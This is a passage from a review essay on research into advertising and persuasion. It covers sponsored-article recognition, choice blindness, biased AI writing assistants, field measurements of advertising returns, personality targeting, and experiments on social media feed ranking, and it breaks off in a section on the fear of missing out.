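Sponsored articles lack many of the usual signs of advertising. An advertiser pays for a piece that resembles the publication's own journalism, and a small label discloses the payment. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an article of this kind, varying the wording of the label and whether it appeared at the top, middle or bottom. Only 17 people (7%) identified the article as advertising.

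People were more likely to recognise the advert when it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it had a vaguer label such as "brand voice" or "presented by". Only 17 people recognised it, so the experiment can't show precisely how large the difference is. Recognition was also more likely when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than when it was at the top, where publishers often put it.

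Wojdynski and Evans then tracked the eye movements of another 60 readers, which helps to explain the result. About 90% looked at the label when it was in the middle of the article, 60% when it was at the bottom and 40% when it was at the top. Readers may have learned to skip the strip above a headline because it usually holds a banner advert. But only about 18% of these readers recognised the article as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without realising that the article was an advert.

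In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2019) showed a sponsored article to a nationally representative sample of 738 American adults. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Younger people, more educated people and those who read the news mainly for information recognised it more often.

These rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. David Hyman and colleagues (2017) showed people examples of online content and asked directly whether each was paid for. Even then, only about 37% said sponsored content was paid for, compared with 81% for ordinary adverts. A direct question makes people look for signs of payment, which readers rarely do at home, so the lower figures are probably closer to everyday reading.

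How much it matters that readers fail to recognise an advert is less certain. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's study, readers who recognised the advert silently argued with it more, as Friestad and Wright would predict. But recognition was not randomly assigned, and those readers may have been more critical to begin with. The study also found that readers were more receptive when the publisher was open about the payment, so a clear label need not ruin an advert. A chatbot's recommendation gives readers even fewer clues, since it may have no headline, banner or byline that looks out of place.

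### Effects that people misjudge

There are good reasons to doubt people when they say, as they often do, that adverts don't work on them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings displayed in a shop. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Shoppers talked about the knit and the weave when explaining their choices. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

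People see influence on others more readily than on themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. Ye Sun, Zhongdang Pan and Lijiang Shen (2008) pooled 106 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.31 (a d of about 0.65), more than twice the average effect of a fear appeal.

A gap of this kind shows that people are wrong on average, but not whether they overrate the effect on others or underrate the effect on themselves. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2008) tried to find out which. One group of students rated how far they and their classmates agreed with claims about the death of Princess Diana, which gave a baseline. A second group read conspiracy theories about her death, gave the same ratings, and estimated what their own and their classmates' views had been beforehand. These students estimated the change in their classmates' views accurately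 but underestimated the change in their own. They seem to have remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were.

In their first experiment, published with two colleagues in 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped for another. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. He then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of those trials. The figure was no more than about 26% even when it included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something.

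Some participants did not notice that the photograph they had chosen had been swapped for the one they had rejected, and they explained why they preferred the face they were now shown. Some of them cited details that only the new photograph had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. When they asked the participants who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap, 84% said yes.

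The trick also works on things people might buy. Hall and colleagues (2010) offered 180 supermarket shoppers tastes of two jams or smells of two teas, then secretly switched the two before asking the shoppers to sample their favourite again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

Johansson and colleagues (2014) tested whether choice blindness changes preferences, or whether people explain choices they did not make only to be polite or to cover up a lapse of memory. Participants chose between the same pairs of faces a second time. The false feedback made them more likely to pick a face that they had first rejected and then been told they had chosen. They also rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them singly at the end.

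Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) extended this to political opinions, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. They altered some of the participants' questionnaire answers to show the opposite view, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, participants' opinions were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those asked to argue for them. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same results.

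These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with a choice, and that giving those reasons can help turn the choice into a preference. They don't measure the power of advertising, because ordinary adverts don't give people a different photograph from the one they chose.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

AI writing assistants put people in a similar position. When an assistant suggests the next few words of a sentence, it also suggests a reason for holding a view, and someone who accepts the words has made the argument herself.

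Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone, and they were more likely to say they held its view in a survey afterwards. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, because the suggestions also swayed people who took several minutes to write. Most participants did not notice the assistant was biased.

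Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, covering subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Participants' stated views again moved towards the positions in the assistant's suggestions, and most were unaware of both the bias and its influence. Just showing people the assistant's arguments moved them less than the suggestions did, so new information can't account for the whole effect. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

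The warning's failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that an influence loses its power once people know about it. It also means that asking people whether they noticed an influence is a poor way to test whether they are safe from it. But both projects measured opinions shortly after the writing, so they can't show whether the new views lasted, and neither asked anyone to buy anything.

The best-supported form of unnoticed influence is one in which people see a message but misjudge its effect on them. Participants were randomly assigned, so the change in their stated views can be attributed to the slanted suggestions, yet the same participants reported noticing nothing. There is also strong evidence that readers fail to recognise sponsored articles, but it is much less informative about whether those articles change what people want. Advertisers have little reason to use invisible messages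 when visible ones can work on people who believe themselves immune.

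## Field measurements of advertising

Most companies that advertise know little about whether their adverts work, even though they can see their own sales. To measure an advert's effect, a company has to work out what its customers would have bought without it. The customers can't say, because they misjudge how adverts affect them.

Economists try to measure the effects of advertising by comparing people or places that received more of it with others that received less. These field measurements involve real shops and real money, but they usually record purchases rather than preferences.

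### Buyers who would have bought anyway

Suppose a toothpaste company shows Ana an advert because she has been reading about bad breath, and she then buys a tube. The company counts the sale as a success, but she may have been about to buy it anyway. Advertisers pick audiences who are likely to buy. This creates what economists call selection bias, in which people who see an advert tend to buy more than people who don't, even if the advert does nothing.

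*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) shows how misleading it can be to compare people who saw an advert with people who did not. If an advert costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, the advert pays for itself by persuading one viewer in 6,000. Suppose that 5% of ordinary people would buy the product anyway, compared with 5.5% of the people the advertiser targets. Among 6,000 viewers, that difference amounts to 30 buyers, and a simple comparison would credit the advert with all 30 as well as the one it persuaded. Lewis and Rao put the ratio of wrongly credited buyers to persuaded ones at 600 to 1, but that requires a gap of 10 percentage points, which is too large to fit the "very modest" targeting they describe.

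The president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, made this mistake in print in 2008. Lewis and Rao quote him as writing that measuring an advert's effect on online sales was "straightforward" and only required comparing the purchases of people who had seen the advert with those of people who had not. He reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao point out that if this were right, adverts should have cost at least ten times as much as they did.

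### Why huge experiments leave so much doubt

Random assignment removes selection bias, but the effect of advertising can still be hard to detect. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 randomised experiments, most of them with large American retailers and the rest with financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median campaign reached more than a million people.

The difficulty is that purchases vary enormously from person to person. In Lewis and Rao's representative retail campaign, which lasts two weeks, the average customer spends $7. Many customers spend nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. The adverts cost 14 cents per customer, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise average spending by 35 cents:

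- The extra profit is $0.35 × 0.5 = $0.175.
- After the cost of $0.14, $0.035 remains, which is 25% of the cost.
- The effect size is $0.35 ÷ $75 = 0.0047.

That effect size is about one-sixtieth of the average for fear appeals in the laboratory, yet the campaign would be an excellent investment. Attempts to influence people can be commercially valuable even if they barely affect the average person.

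This effect is also very hard to detect. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss it about three times in four. An experiment with 2 million people would detect it about 95% of the time, but the retailer still wouldn't know whether the adverts had paid for themselves. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so. In the published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company with an estimated return of 20% could therefore have lost 30% of its money or made 70%.

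Adverts can still increase sales. In a 2014 paper, Lewis and David Reiley reported an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer, in which online adverts raised purchases by about 5%. Physical shops accounted for 93% of the increase, and people who never clicked on the adverts accounted for 78%.

Lewis and Rao also found that similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising, as expected if none of them gets clear feedback. This makes it less likely that advertisers know exactly which emotion to play on, though they can measure clicks much more easily than profits. The findings may not apply to small firms or new products.

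### eBay switches off its search adverts

Selection bias is especially severe in search advertising, because people reveal what they want by typing it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports what happened when eBay stopped paying for search adverts.

eBay had been buying adverts that appeared when people searched for its own name. In 2012 it stopped doing so on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine while continuing on Google, which served as a comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary search results. People who were looking for eBay had been clicking on the advert because it was at the top of the page, and now they clicked on the free link below it.

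eBay's adverts on searches for products, such as a guitar, had a better chance of finding new customers. eBay switched these adverts off for two months in about 30% of American television regions. They increased purchases by new and infrequent customers, but eBay spent most of the money reaching frequent customers who would have come anyway. Overall, it lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent. A simple correlation between its advertising and its sales would have suggested a return of more than 4,000%.

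eBay was already famous, so a small shop that nobody has heard of might do much better from the same adverts. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

### Television adverts for 288 brands

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) provide the broadest evidence in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, which estimates the effect of television advertising on 288 established brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks. They could not assign adverts at random, so they relied on the fact that the exact week and city in which an advert runs is partly a matter of luck. American companies buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, and fit the rest into whatever slots are left.

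The researchers used weekly sales from 12,671 shops between 2010 and 2014 to test whether a brand sold more when it advertised more than usual, allowing for the shop, the season, the month and the price. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of the border between two television markets, where similar people see different amounts of advertising, and found nearly identical results.

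They express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows from a 1% change in advertising. They measure it over the long run, counting extra sales for up to a year as the effect of each advert fades. The median brand had an elasticity of 0.014.

Suppose a toothpaste brand with that elasticity sells $100 million a year and permanently doubles its advertising. In the researchers' model, sales are roughly proportional to advertising raised to the power of the elasticity, so doubling advertising multiplies sales by 2^0.014, or about 1.0098. Annual sales rise by about $0.98 million.

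Older estimates were higher. Leonard Lodish and colleagues (1995) summarised experiments from the 1980s in which cable companies randomly showed different adverts to different households. They found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products. Reviews of published studies gave averages above 0.15, probably in part because large effects were easier to publish.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra sales from doubling the advertising of a $100 million brand |
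|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and colleagues, median | 0.014 | $0.98 million |
| Shapiro and colleagues, mean | 0.023 | $1.6 million |
| Lodish and colleagues, mean | 0.05 | $3.5 million |
| Reviews of published studies | above 0.15 | more than $11 million |

The median brand spends 2.8% of its revenue on television adverts, so a typical brand with $100 million in revenue would spend another $2.8 million to double them. If it keeps 30% of the roughly $1 million in extra sales as profit, it gains about $0.3 million, for a net loss of $2.5 million. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of brands lose money on their marginal advertising, and that only a third earn more with their television adverts than they would by not advertising at all. They suggest that managers may believe inflated estimates of what adverts earn, or may fear for their careers if somebody shows that the adverts aren't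 profitable.

These figures have several weaknesses:

- Two-thirds of the individual estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the study is much more informative about the typical brand than about any particular one.
- About 7% of brands have a significantly negative elasticity. Adverts rarely put people off a product, so some bias probably remains.
- The method measures departures from a brand's usual advertising. If decades of adverts have made people fond of a cola, the researchers' adjustments treat that fondness as part of normal sales.

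The study also pools adverts of every kind, so it can't show whether frightening adverts sell more than cheerful ones.

### Matching adverts to personality

When everyone sees the same advert, its average effect may hide a large effect on a few people. Advertisers have long hoped to improve on this by fitting the message to the person. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this approach on Facebook in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, years before language models could write a separate message for each reader.

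Facebook let advertisers choose people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers used an older database that combined Facebook likes with personality questionnaires to find likes typical of each personality. People who liked *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to women in both groups. Some adverts suited extraverts ("Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)") and others suited introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"). Each group received both kinds.

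| Audience | Purchases with the introvert adverts | Purchases with the extravert adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 121 among 762,197 women | 62 among 762,218 |
| Extraverted | 90 among 791,270 | 117 among 814,308 |

Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy when the advert matched their personality. That figure is based on only 390 purchases among 3.1 million women. Matching raised the number of buyers from about 10 to about 15 in every 100,000 women and had no effect on clicks.

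Two further experiments advertised apps. In the first, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app when its adverts matched how open they were to new experiences, though the gain was clear only among people who preferred the familiar. The second advertised a puzzle game to a fairly introverted audience. A soothing advert did slightly better than the company's usual excitable one (0.37% of people installed the game, against 0.32%).

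Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these studies were not true experiments. Within the audience an advertiser selects, Facebook's software favours the people it predicts will respond, so those who see an advert are not a random sample. Suppose the introverted audience contains keen shoppers and people who rarely buy. If the software finds the keen shoppers sooner for one advert than for the other, that advert will sell more even if the wording makes no difference. The same person could also see both adverts.

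Matz and her colleagues accepted in their *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software can distort field studies, but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. In the beauty experiment, each kind of advert did better with the audience it was designed for, so the software could have produced this result only by finding better customers when the advert matched the audience. They encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for comparing adverts.

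Those tools had much the same flaw. Even in a test that the platform describes as randomised, it shows each advert to a different mix of users, optimised for that advert, which *The A-B Test Deception* calls "divergent delivery". According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), such tests can still help an advertiser predict which advert will do best on the same platform under the same settings, but they can't reliably show that the wording was the reason.

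Matching probably helps a little, since laboratory studies also suggest this, but 1.54 is not a reliable estimate of how much. The beauty experiment also had no comparison group of women who saw no adverts, so the retailer's reported return of 334% assumes that the adverts caused every purchase, which eBay found to be very wrong in its own case.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, said that it could use personality profiles to influence voters. In 2014 it obtained data that the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also gathered data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. The misuse of personal data is well established and contributed to the record $5 billion penalty that American regulators imposed on Facebook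 in 2019.

There is much less evidence that the profiles changed anyone's vote. The company worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential race, but its executives told the *New York Times* in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles for Trump. The UK's Information Commissioner, after seizing the company's servers, reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard and that some of its employees had doubted their accuracy. Kogan said the profiles were too inaccurate to be much use for targeting adverts.

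One of the 2016 campaigns allegedly used personality profiles to keep people from voting, though Matz and colleagues called this uncertain. In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained what it said was the voter database of Trump's 2016 campaign, which put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category labelled "Deterrence". If the database is genuine, it is evidence that the campaign wanted these people not to vote. It doesn't show that adverts stopped them from voting, or that personality profiles played any part.

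Later experiments suggest that online political adverts have little effect. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Trump that targeted about 2 million voters over eight months in 2020. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It may have raised turnout among people leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it among those leaning towards Trump, by less than half a percentage point each. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political adverts from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

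Neither experiment tested matching adverts to people's personalities. Even if such matching made an advert 50% more effective, the effect would still be very small. It could change the result of a close election, which is a reason for concern, but it is far from mind control.

### Adverts that a machine writes

Advertisers now use AI to write ordinary adverts as well as to decide who sees them. Researchers at Meta (2025) trained a language model called AdLlama to write Facebook adverts, using past click rates as its reward. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, 3.2% of viewers clicked on its adverts, compared with 3.0% for adverts from a model trained to imitate good examples, a relative increase of 6.7%. If appeals to fear or desire get more clicks, this kind of training will favour them even if nobody tells the model to use them.

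Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) randomly paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent and asked them to create adverts for a think tank. The researchers then ran the adverts on the social network X, where they got about 5 million views. Adverts from the two kinds of pair did about equally well, but the pairs with an AI produced more per person.

The clearest gain so far is lower cost. Both trials measured the adverts' performance by clicks, which are a poor guide to sales. In the beauty retailer's campaign, matched adverts led to more purchases but not more clicks, and in Lewis and Reiley's experiment most of the extra sales came from people who never clicked. Chatbots that recommend products in conversation may work quite differently from machine-written banners.

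### Whether advertising makes people buy more

If an advert persuades Ana to switch from one toothpaste to another, one company gains what the other loses. Galbraith complained that advertising makes people want more overall, and sales figures for a single brand can't show whether it does.

Whether advertising increases total sales of a product or only moves buyers between brands seems to depend on the product. People who already brush twice a day have little reason to use more toothpaste, so most of what one brand gains probably comes from its rivals. But when Bradley Shapiro (2018) compared neighbouring counties, he found that one company's television adverts for antidepressants also raised sales of competing drugs. Listerine's adverts presumably had a similar effect on sales of mouthwash. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and concluded that comprehensive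 bans on tobacco advertising reduce smoking, while partial bans do little. Under a partial ban, companies can move their money to whatever form of advertising remains legal.

Even when a whole category grows, households may spend less on something else. Richard Ashley, Clive Granger and Richard Schmalensee (1980) found that changes in total American consumption helped to predict later changes in advertising, but they found no significant evidence of the reverse. Companies apparently advertise more when people are already spending more. Benedetto Molinari and Francesco Turino (2018) reached the opposite conclusion using a mathematical model of the economy, in which advertising makes people want more and so work longer hours to pay for it.

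It is still unclear whether advertising raises total consumption. A slow effect over decades might not show up in short-run movements in national statistics, and a model's results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how adverts affect people.

### Whether advertising makes people less happy

Chloe Michel, Michelle Sovinsky, Eugenio Proto and Andrew Oswald (2019) compared advertising spending with life satisfaction in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011, using surveys of about a million people. When advertising spending rose in a country, people there tended to report lower satisfaction over the next few years. A doubling of spending was associated with a drop in satisfaction of about 3%, roughly half the drop associated with divorce. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for national income and unemployment.

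This is the expected result if adverts make people dissatisfied with what they have. But the evidence is weaker than a sample of a million people suggests, because everyone in a country faces the same national level of advertising, so the comparison rests on only 27 countries. Something else that changed alongside advertising, such as the spread of commercial television, might explain the result.

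Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024), some of them employees of Meta, had a much better comparison, because Facebook has withheld adverts from a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. They asked 53,166 users with and without adverts how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be real. The typical answer was about $32 in both groups. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about $3, so it seems that either most users don't mind the adverts much or the adverts are useful enough to make up for the annoyance.

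Advertising also funds things people enjoy. Shapiro and colleagues cite estimates implying that Americans would pay $135 billion a year to keep television, about twice what companies spent on television advertising in 2019.

The Facebook experiment is compatible with the findings of Michel and her colleagues, because it measured how much people valued Facebook rather than how satisfied they were with their lives. Users without adverts on Facebook still saw them elsewhere. If advertising makes people unhappy by selling their neighbours cars that they can't afford themselves, removing adverts from one person's screen won't help, because the neighbours will still have the cars.

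## Field experiments on ranked feeds

Apart from adverts, most posts in a social media feed are chosen by software that predicts which ones each user will react to. Researchers can test this software's influence by changing the feed for some users and leaving it alone for others. Most of these experiments measure mood or political attitudes, and hardly any measure purchases.

### How engagement ranking works

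When Ana opens a social media app, the software gathers posts it could show her. For each one, it predicts how likely she is to do things such as like it, reply to it or watch it to the end. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's software made ten such predictions, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

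The weights matter a great deal. Those that Twitter published that spring included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the software has two posts for Ana, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's warning that her toothpaste is poisoning her. With some invented probabilities, the scores on these three actions would be:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
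|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.195 |
| Toothpaste warning | 2% | 2% | 5% | 0.705 |

The formula ranks the warning first, although Ana is five times as likely to like the photo. She may reply only to tell the stranger that he is wrong, but that reply counts the same as any other.

Twitter also subtracted from a post's score 74 times the chance that a user would ask to see fewer such posts, or mute or block the author. A 1% chance of that would have pushed the toothpaste warning down the feed. But users rarely tell platforms so directly what they want, so platforms mostly rely on engagement.

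Facebook's ranking weights also favoured strong reactions. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that, from 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020, after its data scientists had found that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse.

The formula favours whatever Ana reacts to, so it could frighten her without anyone at these companies wanting it to. Whether such software can also learn to change what she reacts to is a separate question.

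### Whether bad news gets more clicks

Ranking by engagement will favour alarming posts only if people react to them more. The best evidence on this comes from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait in the early 2010s. For each story, its editors wrote several headlines, showed them to visitors at random and compared the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views.

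In a headline of average length, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. Each positive word lowered the click rate by 1.0%, even though Upworthy promoted itself as a source of positive news.

Words associated with fear reduced clicks, although negative words in general increased them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of fear words reduced the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in sad words raised the odds by 0.7%, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would both attract clicks. They suggest that these emotions may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike reading,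 is public.

The result for fear is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening people reliably holds their attention. However, the researchers identified fear by looking up single words in a dictionary, and a sentence can be frightening without containing any of the dictionary's fear words. The Listerine advert worried readers with the line "Often a bridesmaid but never a bride", which doesn't mention danger.

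Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, announced that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the archive's tests. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used two language models to assess the headlines by meaning instead of counting positive and negative words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer.

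The effect seems to be larger when bad news concerns a social group. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, which uses the same archive, finds that headlines with both negative language and a reference to group identity had a 9.9% higher click rate. At Upworthy's average click rate, that would be only about 14 extra clicks per 10,000 views.

### Whether users want what the software picks

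People may see angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts. To isolate the effect of Twitter's ranking software, Milli and colleagues compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that the software would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

The tweets that the software picked expressed much more anger than the recent ones (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets) and somewhat more anxiety (0.23). They also made readers feel angrier (0.27), slightly more anxious (0.12) and slightly happier (0.12). The software seems to have favoured most kinds of emotion, and anger most of all.

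The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users liked the software's choices very slightly better than the recent tweets overall (0.06), but liked its political choices less (−0.18). The common complaint that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want was therefore right about political tweets, at least on Twitter in 2023, but not about the feed as a whole. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets.

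Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what each user said they wanted. Its tweets expressed less anger and anxiety than those in Twitter's version. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, so giving people what they ask for would not necessarily make them more tolerant.

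This comparison used only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement software had already chosen half of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to rate tweets they might have scrolled past in normal use.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) tested whether a week of changes to the feed could affect people's mood, beyond the momentary anger a single post can cause. The experiment covered 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. Facebook withheld a portion of the posts containing positive words from some users, and a portion of those containing negative words from others. The researchers then counted the emotional words in these users' own posts.

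People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in every thousand (d = 0.02). People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by less than one in every thousand. These effects are about a fifteenth the size of the average fear appeal's effect. Only an experiment with hundreds of thousands of people could have detected them.

The experiment is better known for the public outcry that followed, which *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes. Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking users whether they wanted to take part.

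Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings, since people may copy the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the mood. The same objection applies to *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which used the weather as a natural experiment. It found that rain affected the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. Both studies found that emotional language spreads through a network, but neither shows that a feed can make someone miserable.

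### Feeds and political attitudes

Around the 2020 American election, Meta let academics alter Facebook and Instagram for users who agreed to take part. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about three months. Their samples included roughly 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, including more political posts. But their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

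Two related experiments on Facebook had no detectable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut material from like-minded sources by about a third.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues obtained a different result in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X (formerly Twitter) feeds as the page loaded, so the researchers did not need the platform's permission. The software identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For a week, it showed some people more of these posts and others fewer.

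Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by about the same amount. That is a small change for one person, but it came from a week of reordering posts in a feed that participants already used.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole algorithm instead of one kind of post. In the summer of 2023, X offered both a chronological feed and a ranked one that added posts from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

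The result depended on which feed people had been using before:

- **Switching the algorithm on.** Among 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on current issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed put. Across all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).
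- **Switching the algorithm off.** Among 3,759 people who had already been using the ranked feed, a move to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these opinions. This group was three times as large, so the experiment would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

Neither switch changed people's party loyalties, their hostility towards the other party or their satisfaction with life.

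The direction of the shift matches what the algorithm promoted. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 58% fewer from news organizations. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be certain.

### Why the results differ

Longer experiments did not necessarily have larger effects. Piccardi's experiment changed people's hostility towards the other party in a week, while the Meta experiments lasted months and did not change it.

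A more convincing explanation is that people in the Meta experiment had already been exposed to the algorithm. Nearly everyone on Facebook in 2020 had used a ranked feed for years, so the experiment could test only what happens when the algorithm is switched off. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found. If much of the algorithm's effect comes from helping people choose whom to follow, turning it off later won't undo that effect.

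A weakness of this explanation is that people on X had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who preferred the chronological one were older and more educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

The effect of removing a ranking algorithm also depends on the feed that replaces it, and a chronological feed is not neutral. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed did, which might have offset any benefit of removing the algorithm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had temporarily adjusted its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, which made the ordinary feed milder than usual. Piccardi's experiment avoided the problem of a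 replacement feed by moving one type of post and leaving the rest of the feed alone.

Finally, opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities, according to the University of St. Gallen, where one of the X researchers works. Someone may form a view of a criminal investigation after only a few posts, but she may have belonged to her party for thirty years. The timing of the measurement probably matters too. Milli and colleagues asked people right after each tweet how they felt about the other party, and found that the ranked tweets made them feel worse (−0.17). Such a reaction could easily fade before a survey several weeks later.

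On balance, the evidence suggests that feeds can change political opinions, usually by a small amount. The null results from Meta show that switching off an algorithm for a few months does little, but the algorithm may have had an effect before it was switched off.

All of these experiments are limited because they change the feed for a few people while everyone else's stays the same. If ranking encourages millions of people to write angrier posts, users with a chronological feed will see those posts too. The same limitation affects attempts to measure what social media is worth to its users, since people are on a platform partly because everyone else is.

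### The fear of missing out

The fear of missing out is the worry that other people are enjoying or learning something without you. It could keep people on a platform that they would rather did not exist. To find out whether it does, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked active users about three situations:

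1. **Leaving alone.** The student deactivates her account while everyone else keeps theirs.
2. **Leaving after the others.** The researchers have already offered to pay all the other participating students at her university to deactivate their accounts, and now they ask her.
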